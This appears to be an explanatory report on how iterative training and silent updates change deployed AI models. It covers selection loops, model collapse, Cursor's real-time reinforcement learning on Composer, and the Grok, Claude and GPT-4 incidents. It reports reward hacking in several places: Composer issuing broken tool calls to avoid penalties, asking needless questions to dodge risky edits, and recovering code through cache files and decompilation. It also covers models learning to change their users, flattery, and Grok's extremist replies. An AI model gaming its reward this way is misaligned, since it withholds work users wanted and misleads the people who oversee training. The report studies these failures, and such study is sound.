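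A mild preference can have a large effect over repeated rounds of training. Suppose users choose a flattering answer over a plain one 60% of the time, so that each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5. If 1% of answers are flattering at first, about 37% will be after ten rounds. This assumes that users choose from a very large number of outputs. If they choose between only two, the figure is about 6%. Ferbach and colleagues similarly found that having few options limits how far selection can shift the model.

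They also proved that the average reward keeps rising until only the highest-scoring outputs remain. If each round includes some real data, the reward still ends up above its starting level, but the model stays within a bounded distance of the original. In experiments on simple artificial data and small photographs, selection amplified biases in the reward. This supports Corrêa and colleagues' worry about biased checkers, although the experiments did not involve chatbots or safety training.

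The theory assumes one model and fixed preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) cites work showing that when several models learn from one another's published outputs, the effect of selection can grow, shrink or reverse. It also notes that a model's outputs can change what users like, and therefore what they select next.

### Older theories of systems that change their own data

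*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence their own outcomes. For instance, a traffic app that forecasts a clear road may send enough drivers there to block it. Retraining on the new data changes the predictions, which change the data again. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its predictions produces the same model.

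Suppose that a model predicts a number, that the number would be 10 without any influence, and that each unit of the prediction adds ε to it. Retraining then gives:

next prediction = 10 + ε × current prediction

With ε = 0.5, the predictions go from 0 to 10, 15 and 17.5, and settle at 20. With ε = 1.2, they go from 0 to 10, 22 and 36.4, and keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues worked out general conditions under which retraining settles at a stable point with close to the minimum error. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proved convergence for a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously. A survey, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), describes methods that help by preventing large jumps between versions.

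But a stable model can still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding a stable point produce the worst possible model, because a prediction can make itself come true. Similarly, if a company's chatbot models stop changing from one version to the next, the loop may have settled, but users could still be choosing flattery.

The second theory concerns whether a system has an incentive to change its data. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news recommender that earns its score by predicting clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict, perhaps by driving away readers with unusual tastes. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change that an algorithm causes in its own data. The incentive to cause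 this shift is hidden if the training method gives the system no way to learn from the benefit.

Krueger and colleagues built small tests to find out which training methods reveal the incentive. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict on the next turn. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not learn to exploit this. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. These programs often learned to make the wrong prediction now to get an easier task later. In a simulated news service, the outer loop also produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests, although the researchers had designed the simulation to allow such changes.

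This distinction exposes a gap in the argument about iterative deployment. Corrêa and colleagues' cycle keeps traces because they are valid, so it does not reward a model for making future tasks easier or future users less demanding. But if a company also chooses between finished models by their long-term effect on users, that selection can reward a model for changing its users, even if no individual training step does. OpenAI made a similar choice when it favoured the version of GPT-4o that brought people back each day.

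Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each program between separate copies of its environment, so that it could not benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

### Model collapse

A third possibility is that models trained repeatedly on model-written text get worse. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises the main findings. Shumailov and others showed in 2024 that rare kinds of output disappear and the model drifts towards a poor approximation of the original data, an effect they called model collapse. Alemohammad and others found that quality or diversity declines when each generation of models gets too little fresh real data.

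Collapse can happen even if nobody prefers one answer over another. If a model gives an unusual answer 0.1% of the time and the next model learns from 1,000 of its answers, there is a 37% chance that the unusual answer is missing from the data. If so, a model that copies its data faithfully will never give that answer, and neither will its successors. Fresh real data can restore lost answers, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) cites evidence that it reduces collapse.

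Training only on selected outputs does not necessarily preserve variety. In Ferbach and colleagues' theory, a model trained this way also loses diversity, because only the highest-scoring outputs remain. Corrêa and colleagues ran their cycle for up to ten generations and saw no sign of imminent collapse. However, their design gave considerable protection against it, since they kept all the earlier valid traces that the shortest-plan rule allowed and restarted from the original model each time. They accept that selection may only delay collapse.

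### Tests of the safety claim

The experiments by El and Zou and by Williams and colleagues come closer to testing the safety claim than the planning experiment does, because simulated people replaced the checker. The models usually became less honest or more harmful. But Williams and colleagues also trained their models to avoid badly rated replies, and in both experiments the researchers chose approval as the training signal. Neither experiment shows what happens when selected answers make up a small part of a large body of web text.

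In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) studied a related loop in explicit RL. Developers often try to correct a reward model's mistakes by retraining it on answers from the latest version of the chatbot. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this can make the mistakes worse. The chatbot finds answers that the reward model overrates, those answers dominate the new training data, and retraining reinforces the error. They call this alignment collapse.

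Their remedy adds a term to each answer's reward that takes account of how the answer will change the reward model. In its simplest form, the term is:

−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²

where r is the predicted reward, U is the true value of the answer, and ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly training on the answer would change its own score. The term penalises overrated answers and favours underrated ones. Since nobody knows U in practice, a second version estimates the error from how the predicted reward changed between two checkpoints of the reward model.

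In a simulation with small neural networks, ordinary training first moved towards the best answer and then drifted away from it, while the corrected version reached it. This happened mostly when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. The researchers then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, for 500 rounds and compared answers to 817 questions that test truthfulness. The corrected version with access to the "true" preferences, which were those of another small language model, beat ordinary training by 440 to 256, with 121 ties. The corrected version that a developer could use won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. These results show that the correction helped, but not that ordinary training had collapsed.

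Gauthier and colleagues want the model to take account of its effect on future training, while Krueger and colleagues want to hide such effects from it. Looking ahead helps the chatbot avoid errors if, as Gauthier and colleagues assume, people's real preferences stay fixed and only the reward model's estimate of them changes. But if the chatbot can change the preferences themselves, looking ahead may teach it to manipulate people.

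Traits may not always grow from one generation to the next. In Vo and colleagues' experiment with number lists, a preference for owls weakened over ten generations. The researchers had kept only outputs in the right format and had not selected for owls, so selection may be what makes a trait grow. The title of a 2026 paper, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, also suggests that growth is limited, since repeating an idempotent operation has no further effect.

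A direct test of the safety claim would need a comparison group. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites findings that fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the data are harmless. If a model refused fewer dangerous requests after several rounds of user selection, the fine-tuning alone might be the cause. Researchers could train one series of models on the answers users kept and another on the same number of randomly chosen answers, then compare refusals and honesty in each generation. Corrêa and colleagues made a similar comparison for planning in Blocksworld, but with unequal amounts of data.

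Such a test would also show whether the implicit reward is strong enough to matter alongside the rewards companies write themselves. A company that runs explicit RL on its live users, as Cursor does, can at least inspect and change its reward.

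## Cursor's coding model, retrained on live users every few hours

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models, including the company's own model, Composer, and models from other developers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions and releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Cursor writes the reward itself, so it can correct the reward when something goes wrong, and it has described two occasions when it had to. Nearly all the evidence comes from Cursor, a vendor describing its own product.

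### The first version, for code suggestions

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handled over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so Tab also had to learn when to suggest nothing.

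In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The reward Cursor actually used also depended on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

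Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions per request as before, and the improvement came from showing them fewer unwanted ones.

### The five-hour cycle

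Composer is harder to score than Tab, because a single request can lead it to read files, run commands and change code in several places. Each cycle of what Cursor calls real-time RL has five steps:

1. Cursor gives users the current checkpoint and collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from their sessions.
2. Its software turns users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts all the model's weights.
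4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests to look for significant declines.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, declined to describe the reward signal but said that Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about what the model produced.

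Live training follows a much longer period of ordinary RL. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on simulated coding sessions that match the real product as closely as possible. Cassano explained that the model has to be good before live training begins, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give feedback on it.

Jackson and colleagues turned to real users because simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person who directs the work. A program that imitates users will get some of their reactions wrong, and the model will learn from those errors. Another weakness of simulation, according to Cassano, is that models can sometimes tell that they are in an artificial environment and try tricks that have earned rewards there.

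### Why the data have to be fresh

Cursor tries to train each checkpoint on user sessions with that same checkpoint (on-policy data), so it has to release each new checkpoint to see how users react to it.

Training on old data can make a model overdo a behaviour that users initially liked. Suppose users like it when Composer adds a short comment to its code, but it rarely does. Training will make comments more common, and at some point users will find them excessive. Fresh data would reflect that change, but in old data comments would still earn extra reward, so training would keep making them more common. Jackson and colleagues give this risk as one reason for keeping the cycle short.

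Even fresh data from live users are noisy, because each request produces only one attempt. A poor result may mean that the model did badly or that the task was very hard. In simulation, a developer can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results. With live users, Cursor needs large batches of sessions to average out differences in task difficulty.

The retraining cycle may also have to become longer. When Jackson and colleagues wrote, users typically reacted to a suggested edit within an hour. The group expected future models to work in the background for hours, which would make feedback less frequent but clearer, because users would be assessing a finished piece of work.

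### The reported improvement

Cursor used A/B tests to measure the effect of real-time RL on Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that remain in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Time taken to respond | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but Cursor did not publish the sample size, the margin of error, the length of the test or the starting values. It also did not say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points.

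Chance is probably the least serious worry. If users had kept 80% of edits before and the increase was relative, the share would have risen to about 81.8%. With 4,000 independent edits in each group, that difference would be about twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Edits by the same person are not independent, so the test would need more edits, but a company that collects billions of tokens in each cycle could easily get them.

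The first measure is harder to interpret, because a model can raise the share of edits that users keep by attempting fewer difficult ones. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are easy and 20 are hard, and users keep 90% of the edits on easy requests and 50% on hard ones. They keep 82 edits in total. If the model stops attempting the hard requests, users keep 72 edits out of 80. The measure rises from 82% to 90%, but users get ten fewer edits that they wanted. Cursor did not report whether Composer made as many edits during the test as before, and one of the faults Cursor found was that the model tended to avoid risky edits.

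The count of dissatisfied messages has a similar weakness, since it misses users who give up without complaining. Both measures may also be close to the reward itself, in which case the A/B test would have the same blind spot that let the flattering GPT-4o update through. The reduction in response time is easier to interpret.

### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which are short instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to issue an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward for failing.

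An invented scoring system shows the incentive. A successful attempt earns +1, a failed attempt earns −1, and a discarded attempt earns nothing. If the chance of success is p, the expected reward for trying is:

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is negative when p is below 0.5, so a broken call scores better than a real attempt on any task that the model will probably fail. If the model makes a broken call when p = 0.4, the user loses a 40% chance of getting working code. Training makes failed attempts less likely but discards broken calls without penalizing them, so they take up a growing share of the model's responses to hard tasks, even if the model has no plan to cheat.

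Tab's reward used the same arithmetic. Cursor deliberately gave Tab a score of zero for showing nothing, because a doubtful suggestion is often worse than none. Discarding bad data accidentally gave Composer a similar way to opt out.

The incentive to make broken calls can also grow during training. Many RL algorithms compare each reward with the average, so a discarded attempt has the same effect as one that earns the average reward. Suppose the chance of success, p, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. The average reward starts at 0, and a broken call is better for the model than a real attempt when p is below 0.5. Once the model makes broken calls on all those tasks, the average reward for the remaining attempts is 0.5, and the threshold rises to 0.75. Cursor has not disclosed whether its live training uses such an average.

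Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the invented system, a broken call would then get a reward of −1. Trying has an expected reward of 2p − 1, which is higher than −1 whenever there is any chance of success, so the incentive to make broken calls disappears.

This works less well in long sessions. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that one faulty tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. For Composer 2.5, the company added a more precise correction. It inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to respond without the hint as it would have with it.

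### Clarifying questions

Cursor based part of Composer's reward on the edits the model made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, because it received no penalty for code it had not written.

Suppose an edit scores +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question scores 0. Asking then scores better on average than editing whenever the chance of success is below 0.5, as with the broken calls. But a question can be the right response when a request is ambiguous. If the answer would raise the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9, most users would rather be asked. Scoring every question 0 treats this one the same as a question that only delays the work.

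Penalising every question would therefore have created the opposite fault, because the model would have guessed what people meant and changed code they wanted left alone. Jackson and colleagues wanted Composer to ask when a request was unclear, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. The proportion of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply without intervention, but Cursor was monitoring it, noticed the decline and changed the reward to stabilise it. Cursor has not published the new reward.

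### Whether users expose the cheating

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that real-time RL gives a model more to exploit, because the reward depends on all the software that collects and interprets users' behaviour. But they argue that the model is also less likely to get away with cheating. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there is nothing outside the test to show that it cheated. Real users are trying to get work done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

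They say this argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, but such a reward could not be hacked. A hack produces a useful report only if the user notices the failure, Cursor records the user's reaction, and that reaction counts against the model. Some faults meet these requirements. For example, if Composer's code crashes immediately and the user deletes it, the reward falls because the edit did not survive.

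Neither of Cursor's examples worked this way. Users would probably have noticed when a broken tool call left their task unfinished, but Cursor's software discarded the evidence. Users could certainly see the clarifying questions, but the reward didn't penalise unnecessary ones. Cursor found this second hack because its staff were tracking how often the model made edits. The live product provided the data, but people had to choose the right measure and recognise the decline in edits as a fault.

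The argument is even weaker for faults that users don't notice in time. Composer might write code with a security flaw that nobody discovers for months, or a test that passes whatever the program does. The user keeps the edit, so it counts as a success in training. The same happens when a programmer accepts code without reading it. If the finished program harms somebody else, such as a customer whose data it exposes, Cursor's data won't include that person's reaction.

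Dissatisfied users may also disappear from the data. Cassano remarked that people don't give feedback on a bad model, and the same applies to a good model that gets worse at one kind of work. Programmers who do that work may switch to another model, leaving fewer of their complaints in the next batch of sessions. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of systems that act through code, describes user feedback as "sparse, delayed, and ambiguous" and only partial evidence of satisfaction.

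Simulated training also makes problems easier to detect than the argument suggests. While training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, Cursor found the model recovering deleted code in unusual ways. In one task, it worked out the format of a leftover cache file and read a missing function's definition from it. In another, it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out for itself. Monitoring tools exposed both tricks without any users being involved or harmed, whereas a fault in live training reaches customers before anybody can correct it.

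### What a test suite can check in five hours

Tests are Cursor's main safeguard when it replaces one checkpoint with the next. The best known is CursorBench, which the company builds from its own engineers' coding sessions. Cursor reports that a typical task is described in only 390 characters and requires changes to 181 lines. The typical change in two widely used public tests is 7 to 10 lines. CursorBench is therefore probably a better guide than those tests to whether a new checkpoint can still do the work people give it.

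Other tests for Composer 2 cover how the model handles ambiguous requests, instructions and interruptions, the quality of its code, and whether it tends to edit when the user only wanted an answer. That last test would not have revealed the problem with clarifying questions, since a model that edits too little should do well on it. Cursor would also need a test for too little editing. Cursor's description of these tests does not mention one specifically for security flaws.

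A short test can also miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one task in 1,000, a suite of 500 tasks has a 61% chance of never triggering it. The same fault would affect about 1,000 of every million tasks in real use.

Small declines can accumulate too. At the fastest rate, Cursor could release 33 checkpoints in a week. If each scored 0.1 percentage points lower than the last on some skill, a comparison of any two consecutive checkpoints would probably miss the drop, but the total loss would be 3.3 points. Cursor could detect the decline by also comparing every checkpoint with a fixed older version. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether it does this.

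Slow effects are the hardest to test for. Meta's team typically ran a week-long A/B test on each version of its characters, which is impossible within a five-hour cycle. Cursor's staff also have little time to try each checkpoint by hand, and the company's description of the cycle does not include such a step. During Composer 2's simulated training, staff noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes using no tool except the command line, behaviours that would not necessarily make the code fail a test.

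### Other companies and later Composer models

No other company appears to have published an account of retraining a large language model on live users and releasing it every few hours. Jain called the method unusual in 2025, when most providers trained on fixed datasets or judgements from paid raters and released a named model every few months. GitHub, which makes the rival assistant Copilot, also trains on users' interactions unless they opt out, but that doesn't require releasing a new version several times a day. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* shows how to reproduce Cursor's basic method with free software, using accepted and rejected code suggestions as the reward, so others could adopt it.

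RL on live data is more common in narrower systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that companies usually confine it to one component and leave the rest of the system in place. Meta's advertising system, for example, uses RL to tune the settings of an existing bidding program. Cursor adjusts all of Composer's weights, which leaves more room for side effects.

Some researchers want more companies to train their models continuously on real use. *Position* (2026) argues that developers waste valuable information when they ignore rewards after release and leave people to decide when and how a model should change. Cursor's A/B results give this view some support, but the two reward hacks are a reason to keep people closely involved, because the automatic cycle would have kept reinforcing both.

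It is unclear whether Cursor still updates its models this way. The company did not mention real-time RL when it announced Composer 2.5 in May 2026. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, and Cursor (2026) presented Grok 4.6 as an early result of their joint work. On 30 November the product became Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

### What users know about the changes

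Cursor released the five-hourly checkpoints through Auto, a setting that chooses a model for each request. A staff member said in the company forum thread *Is auto the same as composer?* that Auto might pick Composer, Claude, Gemini or another model. Staff said in *Which Models used in Auto mode?* that Cursor does not share the full list. GitHub offers a similar setting, but GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) names models that the setting may use.

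Cursor has given practical reasons for the secrecy. In *Auto mode*, another forum thread, staff said the system could not identify which model would answer until the response was complete, and that the setting was meant for people who did not want to learn about models. One user complained in *I'm trying to figure out what model was used when I* that this was acceptable until the model did a bad job. Staff advised users who needed to be certain of the model to select one by name.

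Knowing the model's name would not tell a user which checkpoint they had used. A user who selected Auto in June 2026 found "composer-2.5" on the usage page and reported it as a fault in *ACP*. That label gives the model's version, which could stay the same through dozens of updates. If Auto suddenly starts asking more questions, a programmer cannot tell whether Cursor has changed Composer's weights or sent the request to a different model.

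When Cursor launched Composer 2, it also left out a larger fact, that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After users discovered this, co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

Cursor promises in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* not to train on customers' data if they turn on Privacy Mode. If they turn it off, Cursor may use their prompts, code and editing actions for training. Privacy Mode protects people who work on confidential projects, but it also means that Cursor cannot use their reactions as bug reports. If their work differs from other users' work, a new checkpoint could get worse at it without any change in the reward.

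## Updates that changed behaviour without reinforcement learning

In 2025 and 2026, xAI and Anthropic each attributed serious failures of their chatbots to changes in instructions or software that did not change the model's weights. Frequent updating contributed to these failures, but RL was not directly involved.

### Grok in July 2025

xAI runs a version of its chatbot Grok that replies publicly to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, the company updated code that feeds into this bot. xAI said the update accidentally brought back old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes and conspiracy theories, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports.

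The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July, although xAI says it noticed the problem that morning. The company stopped Grok's public replies but left its private chat open, which fits xAI's claim that the fault was in the X bot's instructions and not in the underlying model.

xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. In a statement that Willison (2025) preserved, it blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. A bot that follows all three may answer an extremist post in the same spirit.

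The line about tone resembles GPT-4o's old instruction to match the user's vibe, which OpenAI said had not caused the flattery. An instruction's effect depends on the model, and a differently trained model might only have been rude when given xAI's three lines. Musk's explanation that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" describes the model as much as its instructions.

Outsiders could not check most of xAI's account. Willison noticed that the line about political correctness was missing from xAI's published history of system prompts. Old code might have stored it somewhere else, but nobody outside the company could confirm that or repeat the ablations. In *No, Grok, No*, Mowshowitz could not tell from some of Grok's answers whether xAI had deliberately steered the model's choice of sources or carelessly let it rely on bad ones.

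Publishing the prompts had been more useful in February 2025, when users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it (Fortune, 2025), and a senior engineer said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone for confirmation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) counts three incidents that year in which xAI deployed Grok on X with a faulty system prompt. The company blamed two on employees and one on a bad update.

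### Claude in August and September 2025

Claude users began complaining about worse answers in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the software that serves its models.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. From 5 August it affected 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the misrouting far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of the model's requests.

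The second fault, a wrong setting on one type of chip, began on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that made no sense in context, so someone who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer.

The third came from an attempted repair. At each step, a model calculates the probability of every possible next token, and the serving software discards unlikely tokens and picks at random from the rest. Some of Anthropic's calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they sometimes gave different results for which token was most probable, and the software discarded that token by mistake. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August it corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. Without the workaround, the same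 prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even a low error rate can affect many users. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice, Anthropic's system tended to keep sending the same person to the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

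Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests and tries changes on small groups first. It says its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Small faults are also hard to distinguish from chance. If a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and a fault ruins 0.8% of its answers, its score falls by about 0.6 percentage points, which is smaller than the standard error of about 1.3 points. A test run on a correctly configured server would miss the routing fault, so Anthropic promised to test its production systems continuously.

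Anthropic's privacy rules also limited its engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault appeared, the company announced in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

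Claude Code's users complained again the following spring, for about six weeks according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Once more, Anthropic found three overlapping causes, which it described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Shorter waits but less capable answers |
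| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | Worse coding |

Anthropic deliberately made the first change, which set the default effort to medium. Users had complained of long waits, and Anthropic's tests showed only a slight loss of intelligence at that level. The company explained the new default inside the product, but most people kept it and many disliked the results.

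The second was a programming error. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept doing so on every later turn. Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made earlier decisions. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments also made the error harder to reproduce inside the company.

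The third change was meant to offset the new model's tendency to write too much. Anthropic added a line to the prompt telling the model, Claude Opus 4.7, to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing showed no decline in performance. The company ran a broader set of tests only after receiving complaints, removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance with the instruction. The instruction also affected two older models that were less wordy.

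Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were justified even though the models had not caused the problems. Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence, and have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Suspicions that a company has quietly made its model worse go back to ChatGPT's first year. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the paper's first draft, GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March but only 2.4% in June. Scientific American repeated this result in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

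Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was really checking for divisors. They argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost ability.

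Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. Their revised results for GPT-4 include:

| Measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime and composite numbers identified correctly | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Code that passed its tests exactly as written | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Code that passed after removal of extra text | 52.0% | 70.0% |
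| Medical exam questions answered correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The March version's 84% may not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's finding, because the two tests used different kinds of composite numbers. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with such small factors. A model that answers "prime" unless it notices a small factor could therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second. The June version usually answered without any reasoning, even when asked to think step by step, so it didn't look for small factors.

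The code results show even more clearly how a change of format can look like a loss of ability. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, the programs were better than in March. But the prompt had asked for code only, and a business's product that fed the answers straight into other software would have stopped working.

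Average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. GPT-4's medical score fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old errors and made new ones. To estimate how much variation was due to chance, Chen and colleagues gave each GPT-3.5 version the opinion survey twice. The March version changed 2.8% of its answers between runs, and the June version changed 7.0%. Between the two versions, 27% of answers differed, far more than chance would explain.

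### Changes under an unchanged name

OpenAI had labelled the March and June versions separately. More recent studies look for changes that companies make without changing the model's name. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 connections through which developers can use models from 10 providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the likeliest first tokens in the reply. For each token, they averaged the logarithm of its probability over one day (ā₁) and the next (ā₂), and then calculated:

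S = the average of |ā₁ − ā₂| over all the tokens

An S value of 1 means that the probabilities typically shifted by a factor of about 2.7. The researchers reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which users might expect to be stable. They found none in OpenAI's 19 connections, although such a strict threshold could miss small updates. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new software or hardware. When the researchers asked some of the providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

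*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found a large change in GPT-5's behaviour in simulated conversations with people who were developing delusional beliefs. In August 2025, GPT-5 accessed through OpenAI's developer service showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o hardly changed in the same comparison, so a difference in testing is a less likely explanation. However, the study used only 14 opening prompts, and the August results came from another project. The model name used in the tests may also be one that OpenAI openly redirects to newer versions.

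*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model developers disclose about such changes. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one tested. None of the seven developers with a public chatbot disclosed the exact model version behind it. Six of the nine had terms of service that restricted independent benchmarking or could discourage it.

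*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) suggests that businesses write down what they require from a model and block any update that fails their tests. Blocking an update works only while the provider keeps the old version available.

### Telling the causes apart

The most direct way to tell whether training caused a change in behaviour is to check whether the model's weights changed. A provider could show this by publishing a hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if the file does. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that hosts models, already identifies its deployments by hash. Without a hash, outsiders can compare services that run the same model. The fault that put Thai characters into Claude's answers affected Anthropic's own service but not Amazon's or Google's, and it began in three models on the same day. Software shared by the three models on Anthropic's service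 explains that pattern much better than training does.

If the weights did change, reinforcement learning is only one possible cause of the new behaviour, because supervised fine-tuning changes weights too. Determining which one caused it requires a training run without the suspect reward.

Undoing the update is another good test, if the company restores exactly what it changed. Adding a new instruction is much weaker evidence. In July 2025 Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering open-ended questions, because it inferred that it should agree with him or xAI. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI responded by changing the system prompt. A new instruction can suppress a habit that comes from training, as OpenAI tried to do when it told Codex not to mention goblins.

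A problem can disappear when a company reverses an update even if its underlying cause lies elsewhere. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, there was no detectable difference between training on correct advice alone and training on data that was up to three-quarters harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights produced steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. If a company turned off reasoning in such a model to save money, the bad answers would appear to start with that change and would mostly disappear when the company reversed it, although their cause was in the weights. Nothing suggests that this happened when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort. The result does mean that companies should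 test their models under every reasoning setting they offer.

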